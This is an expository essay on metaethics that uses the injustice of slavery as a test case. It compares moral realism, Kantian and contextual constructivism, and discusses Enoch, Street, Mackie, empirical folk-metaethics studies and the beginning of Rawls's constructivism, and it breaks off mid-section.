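# What Kind of Thing Is a Value? Moral Realism, Kantian Constructivism and Contextual Constructivism Compared

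## What is being asked when we ask what a value is

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what morality is, as opposed to what it requires. Someone doing ordinary ethics asks whether slavery is unjust, or whether a doctor may help a patient to die. A metaethicist asks what, if anything, makes the judgement "slavery is unjust" true. This judgement is a good test case because hardly anyone now disputes it, yet philosophers who agree about slavery still give incompatible accounts of what they are agreeing on.

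Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Kantian constructivists, following Immanuel Kant, hold that correct reasoning about what to do determines what is right, and that its conclusions bind every rational agent. Contextual constructivists hold that people make values through their actual valuing and the practices they share over time. This three-way comparison comes from Jocelyn Maclure's *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* (2020). Maclure adapts the "Humean constructivism" of Sharon Street's *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), the view that an agent's reasons follow from whatever values the agent starts with.

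### What exists and what people can know

Moral ontology is the study of whether moral values exist and what their existence consists in. Moral epistemology is the study of how people can know or justify moral judgements. The two are easy to confuse, usually because people assume that if values depend on human minds, nobody can know anything about them.

Whether a fact depends on what people think is a separate question from whether anyone can know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone believes, but its $1,000 value depends on people, because if everyone thought it worth more, it would be worth more. A jeweller can still know the price. Moral realism also doesn't guarantee moral knowledge, since a philosopher could hold that moral facts are independent of all human thought and that no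 one has ever had a justified belief about them.

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements can be true or false. Two well-known positions fall outside the dispute between realists and constructivists. Expressivists hold that a person who calls slavery unjust is voicing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than reporting a fact. Error theorists accept that the speaker means to report a fact but hold that there are no such facts, so the judgement fails just as "God loves you" does if there is no God.

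Realists and constructivists are both cognitivists, and both think that some moral judgements are true, so cognitivism cannot distinguish them. Maclure warns against treating "realism" and "cognitivism" as synonyms, though some philosophers use "realism" loosely enough to invite the confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) says realists agree only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. It treats the independence of those facts as a further commitment that some realists add. A constructivist could accept the two shared claims without changing any view. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2025) points out in *Beyond minimalism* that some relativists could accept them too, and argues that realism also needs a commitment to objectivity. Only the stricter sense of "realism", which includes the further commitment, is useful for a comparison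 with constructivism.

The word "true" also does less to distinguish the positions than one might hope. On a minimalist theory of truth, to call a sentence true is merely to assert it again, so an expressivist who condemns slavery can add "and that's true" without taking on any further commitment. The disagreement must therefore be about what the truth of a moral claim depends on.

### Independent of what?

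The realist claim is usually called stance-independence. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) defines realism as the claim that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. These attitudes include desires, approval and disapproval, explicit judgements about what is good or right, and the unreflective sense that something calls for a response.

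Realists accept that many moral truths depend on somebody's attitudes. A crude reading of the definition would have them deny this, which would be absurd. Street's example is the judgement that Hitler was morally depraved, which would have been false had he valued peace and universal human rights instead of dictatorial power and genocide. Hitler's attitudes are part of what is being judged. Realists claim that, given those attitudes, he was depraved whatever stance anyone, including Hitler, takes towards that truth, either now or after reflection.

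The same holds for slavery. Part of what is wrong with it may well be that enslaved people hate it and want to leave, and a realist can accept this. But the realist denies that people's actual or hypothetical condemnation makes slavery unjust.

Moral realists deny that values depend on what anyone thinks or would think. Suppose someone proposes that slavery is unjust because calm, impartial and fully informed people would condemn it. This proposal makes the injustice of slavery depend on a hypothetical verdict, so it is not realist, though it can sound realist because no actual person's opinion settles the question. A realist would say instead that such people would condemn slavery because it is unjust and they are well placed to notice. The blog post *Attitudinal Pleasure and Normative Stance-Independence* (2016) quotes the standard wording of the realist view, that normative facts (facts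 about what is good, or what there is reason to do) do not hold "by virtue of their ratification from within any given actual or hypothetical perspective".

The distinction is less clear in some cases. The same post discusses a suggestion by the philosopher David Sobel that pleasure is a problem for stance-independence. If pleasure is just liking a sensation, and liking is a stance, then the goodness of pleasure seems to depend on a stance. The post replies that it is not clear the stance is what makes pleasure good. This looks like the Hitler case again, with the liking as part of what is good rather than a judgment that determines whether it is good.

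Cuneo's more recent definition, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, counts a fact as stance-independent roughly when the full metaphysical account of it mentions no stances, actual or counterfactual. Read strictly, this would exclude the fact about Hitler, since a full account of his depravity would have to include what he valued. The general fact that anyone who values genocide is depraved would still count as stance-independent, provided no one's approval or disapproval makes it true. Cuneo's arguments concern fundamental moral facts, which suggests that the disagreement is about general facts of this kind.

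Stance-independence also differs from universality. Someone might believe that different duties bind different castes simply because that is how the universe is. That person is both a relativist and a realist. A constructivist can think that one set of requirements binds everybody, as Kantians do.

### Being wrong without realism

People can be wrong about what is right, and constructivists can accept this as well as realists. So the possibility of error doesn't by itself establish realism, though people often argue for realism by inferring from it that there must be something to be wrong about.

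Reflective equilibrium, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, is the state in which a person's considered judgements and general principles support one another after revision. Considered judgements are ones made calmly, with decent information and nothing to gain from the answer. The person looks for general principles that would account for these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement clash, the person revises one or the other, depending on the arguments. In the "wide" version that Rawls favoured, the person also weighs rival principles and relevant theories from outside ethics. Knight stresses in *Reflective Equilibrium* that even the firmest starting convictions are only provisional fixed points.

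On a simple constructivist view that Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, they would judge that they do. A slave-owning planter in the 1780s might see no reason to free his slaves, yet sincerely believe that every human being has a natural right to liberty. If sustained reflection would lead him to give up the first opinion and keep the second, then on this view he already has a reason to free them, even though he would deny it. The view can therefore explain why he is mistaken without appealing to any stance-independent fact.

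So both sides can say that a judgement may be true even when the person concerned rejects it. They disagree about whether its truth depends on that person's attitudes as a whole. If everything the planter values changed, so that no amount of reflection would turn him against slavery, then on this simple view he would no longer have a reason to oppose it, whereas a realist would say that what he does is just as unjust as before.

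Most philosophers who use reflective equilibrium treat it as a method for finding out what to believe. A realist can use it that way too, much as a scientist adjusts theories and observations to each other. The constructivist in Street's example goes further and says that the truth of a judgement consists in its being part of the equilibrium. That is a claim about moral ontology, while the method belongs to moral epistemology, so philosophers can agree on the method and still disagree about the claim.

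Disagreement between two people raises the same issue. If one says that torture for fun is wrong and the other says it isn't, most people feel that one of them is mistaken. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, accepts that realists explain this feeling easily but denies that only they can explain it. Hopster proposes "standpoint-invariance" as an alternative to independence from attitudes. Roughly, a judgement is objective if it holds from every practical standpoint. A practical standpoint is the point of view of a creature that already takes some things to be valuable, so anyone who rejected an objective judgement would be wrong by their own values.

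People also have this feeling less consistently than philosophers tend to assume. Hopster reports a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues in which most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but treated it as an objective one in only 15% of cases. The figure for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday was 60% to 85%. In such experiments, researchers typically ask whether one party to a disagreement must be mistaken. A "yes" is compatible with both realism and standpoint-invariance, so even a unanimous "yes" would not distinguish between them.

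### Constructivism about what is right, and about what values are

The word "constructivism" covers two quite different kinds of theory, and arguments for one often get credited to the other.

As a normative theory, constructivism is about which moral principles people ought to accept. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), these are the principles that agents would endorse in some idealised process of deliberation. As a metaethical theory, constructivism is about what moral truths are. On this view, what agents would agree to under the right conditions determines what is morally true, and there are no moral facts independent of that agreement.

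The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a test on which an act is wrong if it breaches a principle that no one could reasonably reject. The test condemns slavery, since the people enslaved have every reason to reject a principle that permits it. But a test can detect a property without creating it, as litmus paper does when it turns red in acid. A realist might use Scanlon's test this way, to detect wrongness that exists independently of the test. Scanlon's own position is mixed. He thinks that breaching such a principle is what makes an act wrong, but that people's reasons for rejecting a principle are facts that nobody constructs.

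Maclure classes Scanlon's test as normative theory, along with Kant's categorical imperative (act only on principles you could will as universal law) and Rawls's original position (a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society). Anyone can accept these as ways of working out what to do without taking a position on what values are. Maclure objects to the further claim that values exist because of such a procedure.

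Some critics doubt that the further claim amounts to a metaethical theory. They object that constructivists have no distinctive account of what moral words mean, and conclude that constructivism is just a family of moral theories. Street argues that constructivism does offer a distinct metaethical view, but that describing it in terms of procedures hides this. On Street's account, moral truths follow from within the practical standpoint, and a procedure is at most a way of showing what follows.

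### What makes it true that slavery is unjust

A realist answers that slavery is unjust without qualification, and that the judgement that it is unjust is true because it correctly describes this fact. The judgement was as true in ancient Athens as it is now, and would stay true even if every human being came, after careful thought, to approve of slavery. Realists disagree about whether the fact is a natural one, like the fact that water is H2O, or one that no natural description captures.

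For a Kantian constructivist, the judgement that slavery is wrong is true because no one who reasons correctly about what to do can adopt a principle that permits owning people. Such a principle could not serve as a law for all rational agents, including those enslaved. The requirement to reject it comes from reason itself, so it binds the slaveholder however he feels.

A contextual constructivist points to history. People resisted slavery, argued about it and changed the law, and in doing so established the equal dignity of human beings as a value from which the injustice of slavery follows. That makes the truth about slavery more like the fact that a banknote is money, which holds because people collectively accept it, than like a fact of chemistry. (Street's version would run through the values of each individual instead.)

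### What any account has to explain

Philosophers have no agreed list of what a metaethical theory must explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism calls the range "ill-defined and open-ended", including moral language, motivation, disagreement and the way people acquire their moral attitudes. Moral language does little to separate realists from constructivists, because both take moral sentences at face value. Five other questions separate them more: why values bind us, how we know them, how we can be wrong about them, why people disagree, and how moralities change.

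Suppose a slaveholder profits from slavery and has no wish to stop. If slavery is unjust, that is supposed to count against what he is doing, not merely describe it. Realists have to explain how a fact that does not depend on anyone's concerns can require him to stop. Those who think such requirements come from human desires, practices or institutions seem to have an easier task, but they have to say whether the requirement applies to him even though his own desires don't support it.

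Realists hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. This independence attracts people to realism, but it also makes moral knowledge hard to explain, because everyone could be wrong about such facts. No instrument detects injustice, and, as David Hume observed in the eighteenth century, no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises solely about what is. Moral knowledge is easier for constructivists to explain because they tie moral truths to human reasoning or valuing.

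Constructivists lose their advantage when it comes to explaining error. The example of the planter shows that they can say an individual is mistaken. It is much less clear what they can say about a whole society that endorses slavery and would still endorse it after reflection.

Disagreement has traditionally counted against realism, because if there are moral facts, we might expect inquiry to have brought people closer together. Realists reply that many moral disputes depend on non-moral facts, and that self-interest distorts judgement, as it plausibly did for slaveholders. They add that two people disagree, rather than merely differ, only if what one says contradicts what the other says. This challenges any constructivist who ties moral truth to a particular standpoint, because if the slaveholder and the abolitionist each speak truly from their own standpoints, it is hard to see how their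 claims contradict each other.

Finally, moralities change, and most people think the abolition of slavery was a change for the better. If people discovered that slavery was wrong, as they discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, a realist has to explain why the discovery came so late and met such resistance. If they instead made a new value, a constructivist has to explain why it is better than the old one, and by what standard.

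## Moral realism and values that hold whatever anyone thinks

Realists disagree about what kind of fact the injustice of slavery is. Naturalists think it is a fact that the sciences could study. Non-naturalists think it is a fact of its own kind. Other realists treat it as a truth about what people have reason to do. Most objections to realism are much stronger against one of these views than against the others.

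### Values as natural properties

Natural properties are traditionally those that scientists can properly investigate, as Brady explains in the introduction to *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011). The sciences include psychology and economics, so being anxious and being poor are natural properties. In the 1980s the philosophers Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon, Peter Railton and David Brink argued that being good and being unjust are natural properties too.

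Goodness is often compared to health. Health is a cluster of conditions, such as a sound heart and restful sleep, that tend to occur together because each helps to sustain the others, so no single measurement shows that someone is healthy. Boyd thinks goodness is a similar cluster, made up of the things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship or some control over one's own life, and the social arrangements that help these goods support one another. Slavery frustrates almost all of those needs, and on this view its injustice consists in such facts. Brink instead says that natural facts make up moral facts without being identical to them, much as particles make up a table.

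Railton holds that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of her, who made no mistakes in reasoning, would want her actual self to want it. Something is morally right if it would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. On this view, slavery is unjust because it could look rational only to someone who left out the interests of the enslaved. Railton adds that societies that neglect a large group's interests tend to suffer unrest, so injustice has effects that historians can observe. Sturgeon likewise argues that the injustice of slavery helps explain why people came to oppose it.

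Railton's definitions can look constructivist because they mention what people would want. Whether they are depends on why rightness consists in serving everyone's interests equally. The view is realist if rightness would consist in this whatever attitudes people had. People's wants would then be only part of what a moral judgement is about, like Hitler's values in Street's example. If rightness consists in this only because people care about impartiality, the view is constructivist.

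The classic objection to naturalism comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). For any natural description, such as "produces the most pleasure", a competent speaker can agree that an act fits it and still sensibly ask whether the act is good. If "good" simply meant "produces the most pleasure", that would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Naturalists can reasonably reply that two expressions can pick out the same property without having the same meaning, and that it may take investigation to find this out. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is.

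Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned the reply against naturalists in the early 1990s. "Water" refers to H2O because H2O is what people were interacting with when they learned to use the word. Boyd thinks moral words similarly refer to whichever property has regulated their use. The inhabitants of a distant planet might use "unjust" to criticise institutions, just as people on Earth do, while a different natural property, one that slavery lacks, regulates their use of the word. If an abolitionist from Earth calls slavery unjust and someone from the other planet denies it, Boyd's account implies that they are talking about different things and may both be right. Yet they seem to disagree about something important. Constructivists have the same difficulty with the slaveholder and the abolitionist, so a realist who wants to use it against constructivism should not be this kind of naturalist.

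### Values as facts of their own kind

Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property that no natural description can capture. His best-known recent successors are Russ Shafer-Landau and David Enoch. Shafer-Landau accepts that each case of injustice is made up entirely of natural features, but denies that injustice is identical to any natural property. Enoch calls his position Robust Realism. McPherson and Plunkett summarise it as the view that ethical facts are "ungrounded, irreducibly normative, and psychology-independent". This means that nothing more basic makes them hold, nobody can restate them without using words like "ought" or "reason", and they do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

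Only the most general facts can be ungrounded. The injustice of slavery in eighteenth-century Virginia depended on what slaveholders did to people there. It also depended on the general truth that treating people in this way is unjust, and a robust realist thinks nothing further explains that truth. Enoch also accepts that normative facts cause nothing, so on his view the injustice of slavery did not bring about abolition, although people's belief that slavery was unjust may well have.

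Non-naturalists can easily explain why moral questions seem to remain open even when all the natural facts are known, and how the abolitionist and the slaveholder contradict each other. But their view requires a kind of fact that plays no part in any science.

### Values as truths about reasons

T. M. Scanlon, Charles Larmore and Derek Parfit take the idea of a reason as basic, meaning that it cannot be defined in simpler terms. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing, believing or feeling something. Many philosophers who start from reasons use them to explain value. On this account, to be valuable is to have other features that give people reason to respond favourably. A friend's kindness is a reason to trust her, and her being a good friend is not a further reason.

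In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon treats a reason as a relation between a fact, a person, the person's circumstances and an action. For example, the fact that a building is on fire is a reason for someone inside to leave. This claim combines an ordinary fact, that there is a fire, with a purely normative truth, that a fire would count in favour of leaving. The normative truth holds whether or not any building is burning. A realist of this kind can say that slavery is unjust because it involves buying and selling people and taking children from their parents to sell them, and because these practices count decisively against any institution that permits them.

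Scanlon denies that this requires a special realm of objects. Mathematicians need only mathematical standards to establish that there is a prime number, 11, between 10 and 12. Practical reasoning also has its own standards, and Scanlon thinks its conclusions need no outside support as long as they do not conflict with those of science or some other field. Parfit similarly held that there are irreducibly normative truths but that they have no weighty implications about what exists. Larmore accepts a stronger metaphysical claim in *The Autonomy of Morality* (2008), that reality contains reasons as well as physical and psychological facts. On this view, reasons are not objects but consist in how ordinary facts bear on what people might do, as thin ice bears on a plan to go skating.

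It is not obvious that Scanlon and Parfit can have moral truths while assuming so little about what exists. If good reasoning by the standards of a field is enough for truth, a Kantian constructivist could agree and add that the standards *make* the conclusions true. To remain a realist, Scanlon has to say that we use good practical reasoning to discover reasons that were already there. It is then fair to ask what was there, and "reasons, but in no weighty sense" isn't much of an answer. Of the three kinds of realism, this is the closest to constructivism, and the disagreement between them can be quite hard to state.

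### Does deliberation require normative truths?

Enoch has done more than most realists to give positive arguments for the view, as opposed to defending it from attack. The best known borrows from the philosophy of mathematics. Many philosophers believe in numbers because physicists cannot do without them. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* Enoch argues that irreducibly normative truths deserve belief for a similar reason, except that people need them for deciding what to do and not for explaining anything. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the version in Enoch's book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) roughly like this:

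1. If something is indispensable to an indispensable project, we are justified, for that very reason, in believing that it exists.
2. Deliberation is an indispensable project.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

A project is indispensable if taking part in it is not rationally optional. Something is indispensable *to* a project if giving it up would destroy or greatly weaken the reason for taking part.

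Enoch gives the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. She is trying to make the right choice, which feels different from taking one of a dozen identical cereal packets off a shelf. Enoch infers that she must think there are reasons that would make a choice right. He does not think her desires can make it right, because while she deliberates she knows that they are merely her desires, and she can still ask whether to act on them.

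Worsnip grants for the sake of argument that deliberation requires such truths, and asks why this would justify anyone in believing in them. In science, the justification is that explaining things involves inferring that the best explanation is true, so if people are entitled to explain things, they are entitled to infer that electrons exist. Deliberation involves no comparable inference. People choosing a career think about salaries and talents, without reasoning that whatever deliberation presupposes must exist. Only philosophers reason like that, when they do metaethics, which is rationally optional, unlike deliberation.

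Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, thinks Worsnip asks for too much. On Kelley's reading, it is enough that people would lose much of their reason to deliberate without the belief, even if they could still deliberate. But on either reading, needing a belief is odd evidence that it is true. If deliberation turned out to require a kind of free will that physics rules out, that would be an uncomfortable discovery about deliberation, but it would not change what we know about physics. McPherson and Plunkett object more generally that whatever justifies a belief must have some positive connection with its truth, and that being unable to do without the belief is not such a connection.

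Kelley tries to repair the argument in response to this objection. Someone who wants to know where to buy lion's mane mushrooms has to decide how to get to the market, and what to do if an accident blocks the road. Deciding what to do is therefore part of being a successful inquirer, and inquiry aims at truth. Kelley concludes that the beliefs deliberation requires are justified by their role in the search for truth. This restores only a rather loose connection with truth. Good decisions help people find mushrooms, but it doesn't follow that believing in irreducibly normative truths helps them make good decisions.

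Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, argues that deliberation does not need robust normative truths. Lenman plans to drive to Scotland on Christmas Day, when only petrol stations will be open, and works out that it would be sensible to take chicken sandwiches. This deliberation can go well or badly, judged by Lenman's own aims, which include not having to eat petrol-station food. Enoch would object that the aims themselves are arbitrary. Lenman replies that a single unexplained urge to switch on radios would be arbitrary, but that most people have thousands of aims and can criticise each in the light of the others. As a whole these aims may be an accident of human nature and upbringing, but they still provide a standard, which is all that deliberation needs. Lenman calls deliberation without robust normative truths "schmeliberation" and says that it feels exactly the same from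 the inside.

Lenman also imagines Enoch losing his belief in Robust Realism. It is hard to believe that he would stop making decisions. He would still care about his family and his own happiness, and would keep thinking about how to act on those concerns.

This seems to me the more serious objection when comparing realism with constructivism, because a constructivist could accept the first two premises and still reject the third.

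A Humean constructivist such as Street thinks that standards of this kind are all that anyone has or needs. (Lenman is an expressivist, but the objection doesn't depend on that.) For the argument to give him an advantage, Enoch would have to show that such standards are too arbitrary to deliberate by, which is what the two sides already disagree about.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because it concerns normative truths in general. Kelley says that deliberation commits people to the existence of some normative truths, but to hardly any in particular. A truth about taking the means to one's ends might be enough to satisfy that commitment, and a slaveholder could comfortably accept it.

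### Standing one's ground

Enoch's other argument starts from a moral claim about how people should settle conflicts. Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to see a film and the other wants to play tennis. They should take turns or toss a coin, and it would be wrong for either to insist. Now suppose that two people find a stray dog, an example from a review of *Taking Morality Seriously* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One wants to look after it until they find the owner, and the other wants to torture it. Nobody thinks they should toss a coin. The argument runs:

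1. In a conflict that is due to mere preferences, the parties should accept an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground.
2. If moral truths depended on people's attitudes, moral conflicts would be due to mere preferences.
3. So if moral truths depended on people's attitudes, it would be wrong to stand one's ground in a moral conflict.
4. It is often right to stand one's ground in a moral conflict.
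5. So moral truths do not depend on people's attitudes.

An abolitionist does not owe a slaveholder a compromise that frees only half the slaves. Enoch thinks moral conflicts resemble factual ones in this respect. If two people disagree about the way to the station, the one who knows the way and has better grounds for her opinion need not agree to walk half the distance in the wrong direction.

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt the principle about preferences. If one person has two watches and wants to keep both, while another has none and wants both, the first does not owe the second a watch. Someone who likes Brussels sprouts need not mix in dog food because somebody else would prefer it. Enoch admits that the principle has exceptions. The principle works well for the film and the tennis, but the friends in those cases care most about being together, which is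 a good reason to compromise whatever they disagree about.

Manne and Sobel suggest that people are entitled to stand their ground because of the importance of getting their way. They test this by keeping the importance constant and changing the kind of disagreement. In one case, the two friends are going to volunteer for the afternoon. One thinks it morally better to help an amateur film society, and the other prefers, on moral grounds, a charity that teaches tennis to troubled young people. This is a moral disagreement, but a minor one, and insisting seems just as unreasonable as it did before. In another case, one friend wants to torture a dog and fully agrees that this is wrong. The friends have no moral disagreement, only conflicting desires, but the other friend should still refuse to compromise.

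These cases are convincing. They explain why the abolitionist may refuse a deal, and the explanation assumes nothing about what moral facts are. Slavery matters enormously to the people enslaved. An opponent of realism still has to explain what importance is, if it is more than importance *to* someone, and Manne and Sobel admit that the crudest subjectivists may be unable to do so.

Most constructivists can also reject the second premise. Kantians do not base the requirement to oppose slavery on preferences, so they are no more obliged to toss a coin than realists are. Enoch describes the argument as one against theories that make moral truth depend on our responses, not as one for moral truth itself. It works best against the view that calling slavery unjust is like saying one dislikes spinach, but nobody in this dispute holds that view.

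### What ordinary people think about moral facts

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch uses a joke about spinach as a test. A child is glad that he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the child treats his dislike as if it were a fact about spinach. Now take someone who is glad not to have grown up in the eighteenth century, because then he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. This isn't funny. It makes as much sense as being glad not to have grown up believing that the sun goes round the Earth.

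In another test, Enoch considers what would be true if people's opinions were different. Top hats would no longer be out of fashion if everyone wore them and thought them stylish, but smoking would still cause cancer if everyone thought it harmless. Discrimination against women looks more like smoking, since it would still be wrong in a society where everyone approved of it.

Enoch cautions that such tests show at most that moral talk aims at objective truth. Similarly, many religious people would say that the doctrines of their faith would be true even if nobody believed them. This shows what would have to be the case for their beliefs to be true, but not that God exists.

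Some realists draw a stronger conclusion from the same observation. They argue that (1) ordinary people experience morality as a realm of objective facts, (2) things are probably as they seem unless there is good evidence to the contrary, and therefore (3) anyone who denies that there are objective moral facts has the burden of proof. One objection to the second premise is that what seems true may only reflect upbringing. The first premise is a psychological claim that psychologists have tested.

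Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about ethics, plain facts, social conventions and matters of taste. The students marked each statement as true, false or an opinion. The researchers then picked five statements that each student felt strongly about, two of them ethical, and told the student that somebody else disagreed. The student had to say whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither was. Goodwin and Darley combined the answers into a score from 1 (least objective) to 3 (most objective). Facts averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34.

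Answers varied widely between individual statements, which makes this result less favourable to realists than it first looks. Of the same students, 68% called it true that firing into a crowd is wrong, and 54% called it true that conscious racial discrimination is wrong. Only 2% called it true that abortion is permissible in the case described, although on average they leaned towards agreeing. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 76 participants whether there *could* be a correct answer, and 79% said yes for racial discrimination and 22% for abortion. Only nine participants gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements.

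Beebe reports that Goodwin and Darley also found, in 2012, that people treat a moral claim as more objective when they think most others agree with it. This could explain why people rate claims about discrimination as so much more objective than claims about abortion. The finding is awkward for realists, who hold that a claim's objectivity doesn't depend on how many people accept it.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, argue that earlier researchers also counted too many answers as realist. If two people from the same culture disagree about discrimination, a cultural relativist will say that the one who departs from the culture's view is mistaken. Pölzler and Wright therefore added a second case, in which the two people come from different cultures and each agrees with their own culture's view. They also explained the difference between moral and metaethical claims, checked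 that participants understood it, and offered a wider choice of answers. They recruited 172 people in the United States, some online and some at a college, and excluded 55, mostly for careless or confused responses.

The remaining 117 participants gave anti-realist answers 77% of the time to questions about morality in general and 89% of the time to questions about particular issues. Half of them were consistently anti-realist and none was consistently realist. On racial discrimination in hiring, the nearest thing on the list to slavery, 98% of answers were anti-realist. Most participants thought moral truth depended on the beliefs of the individual or the culture. The scoring method makes a large difference, however. When Pölzler and Wright scored their own results on particular issues in the older way, the realist share rose from 11% to 40%.

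Their own method has problems too. Most questions offered four anti-realist answers and only two realist ones, so careless answering would favour anti-realism. The list of issues did not include murder or rape. The participants had also just had a lesson in metaethics, and it is hard to know whether the lesson revealed their existing views or gave them new ones.

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) propose in *Folk Moral Objectivism* that people are objectivists about harmful actions they see as unjust. Sarkissian and colleagues had earlier found that people tend to call both parties to a moral disagreement right when the two come from radically different cultures or even different species. Sousa and colleagues thought the design of that research was at fault. They found high rates of objectivism when they changed it, in one study by varying whether the alien party could understand the harmful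 action. Further studies that varied how unjust the harm seemed also supported their proposal. If they are right, most people are probably objectivists about slavery, even if they are not objectivists about abortion.

Taken together, the studies do not support the claim that people experience morality *as a whole* as a matter of objective fact. Brink had already said that his appeal to common sense was "not a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll". He was interested in what moral thinking presupposes, which people may not be able to report. The distinction is reasonable, but a realist who relies on it can no longer cite only how morality seems to ordinary people. Someone also has to show that the presupposition exists. Even then, it might not favour realism over constructivism, and Pölzler and Wright did not offer their participants a constructivist answer.

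### Are moral facts too strange to exist?

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known argument for error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). It is usually known as the argument from queerness, in the old sense of "strange":

1. Moral judgements claim that there are objective requirements, which apply to people whatever they want.
2. Such requirements would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and people would need some special faculty to know about them.
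3. So there are probably no such requirements, and moral judgements that claim there are some are false.

Mackie thought objective values would be strange in more than one way. Plato held that anyone who knew the Good would be drawn to pursue it, and Mackie took objective values to need some such built-in pull. Most realists now deny this, since a slaveholder may know perfectly well that slavery is unjust and not care. Recent defenders of Mackie concentrate on the idea that the slaveholder still has a reason to free his slaves. Brady describes how one of them, Jonas Olson, tries to keep the objection from spreading to reasons of every kind. If someone wants to catch a train, the fact that running would get her there is a reason to run, but Olson thinks this only means that running is a way of catching it. That is not strange, but a reason to free one's slaves when doing so serves nothing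 one wants would be.

Naturalists can say that needs and interests are ordinary things. Mackie's followers will answer that this doesn't meet the objection, because the fact that slavery frustrates human needs does not by itself require anything of a man who doesn't care about those needs. Non-naturalists cannot give the naturalists' reply, and generally respond that moral facts can be strange and still exist. They argue that numbers have no location and cause nothing, yet few people conclude that arithmetic is false, and that the laws of logic would hold even if nobody had ever thought of them.

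The parallel with numbers holds for existence, but facts about numbers don't give anyone a reason to act. Reasons for belief are a closer parallel. If the evidence shows that the Earth is round, a person has reason to believe it whatever he wants, just as moral reasons are supposed to apply to him whatever he wants. Someone who rejects all such reasons can hardly say that people *ought* to accept Mackie's conclusion because the argument for it is strong. This is probably the non-naturalists' best reply, and Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) is built around it.

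Arguments of this form can also be used in reverse. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, argues that irreducible normativity is part of what objectivity is, so anyone who believes that anything is objective must accept it. But Dasgupta does not believe in irreducible normativity, and so gives up objectivity as well. Showing that Mackie's objection to moral facts also applies to something else therefore helps only if one is more confident of that other thing than of the objection.

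Non-naturalists find it harder to explain how we know normative facts than to defend their existence. If these facts cause nothing, it is hard to see why human beliefs would match them, and Street makes this puzzle the main case against realism in her evolutionary argument. Enoch answers that evolution "aims" at something like survival, and survival happens to be good, so creatures shaped by evolution tend to have roughly correct beliefs about value. Lenman, who finds this account "starkly incredible", reports that Enoch concedes it involves an element of miracle. Mathematicians face a similar puzzle, but they can point out that physics depends on mathematics, whereas nobody needs non-natural moral facts to explain an observation.

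Clarke-Doane's *Objectivity and Evaluation* uses geometry to illustrate a further difference. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that through a point outside a line there is exactly one parallel to it. In some other geometries there are many parallels, or none. Considered as pure mathematics, these geometries can all be true, each of its own kind of space, and no question remains about which is correct. Suppose morality were like this, with one set of facts about what people ought to do and another, equally real, about what they "ought*" to do. Slavery might violate the first but not the second. A slaveholder who knew all these facts would still have to decide which to act on, and no further fact of either kind would settle that question.

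The same problem arises for realists with a less extravagant view of moral facts. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) holds that little is required for normative properties to exist, so realism needs no exotic metaphysics. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, replies that even if people know many such facts, knowing what they ought to do does not settle what to do. Realists may answer that a person who sincerely concludes that he ought to free his slaves *has* settled the matter, and that any remaining hesitation is weakness, not an open question. That seems right about most people, but it describes how they respond to the fact without explaining why the fact should have authority over them. Christine Korsgaard's complaint against realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is similar.

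## Rawls on justice as the result of a procedure

Korsgaard objected that realists have not explained why a moral fact should have authority over anyone. John Rawls began with the people who have to live under moral principles and asked what they would agree to on fair terms. In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, Rawls (1980) presented the theory from *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as one variant of Kantian constructivism. The text comes from three lectures at Columbia University, usually known as the Dewey Lectures, which introduced the term "constructivism" into moral theory.

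### From persons to principles

Rawls starts with a conception of the person. Citizens have two "moral powers": a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worth living. People are equal because they all have these powers to the degree that social cooperation requires. They are free partly because they can make claims on one another in their own right. Rawls calls them "self-originating sources of valid claims" and contrasts them with slaves, who had no standing to claim anything. Laws against mistreating slaves rested on the interests of their owners or of society at large.

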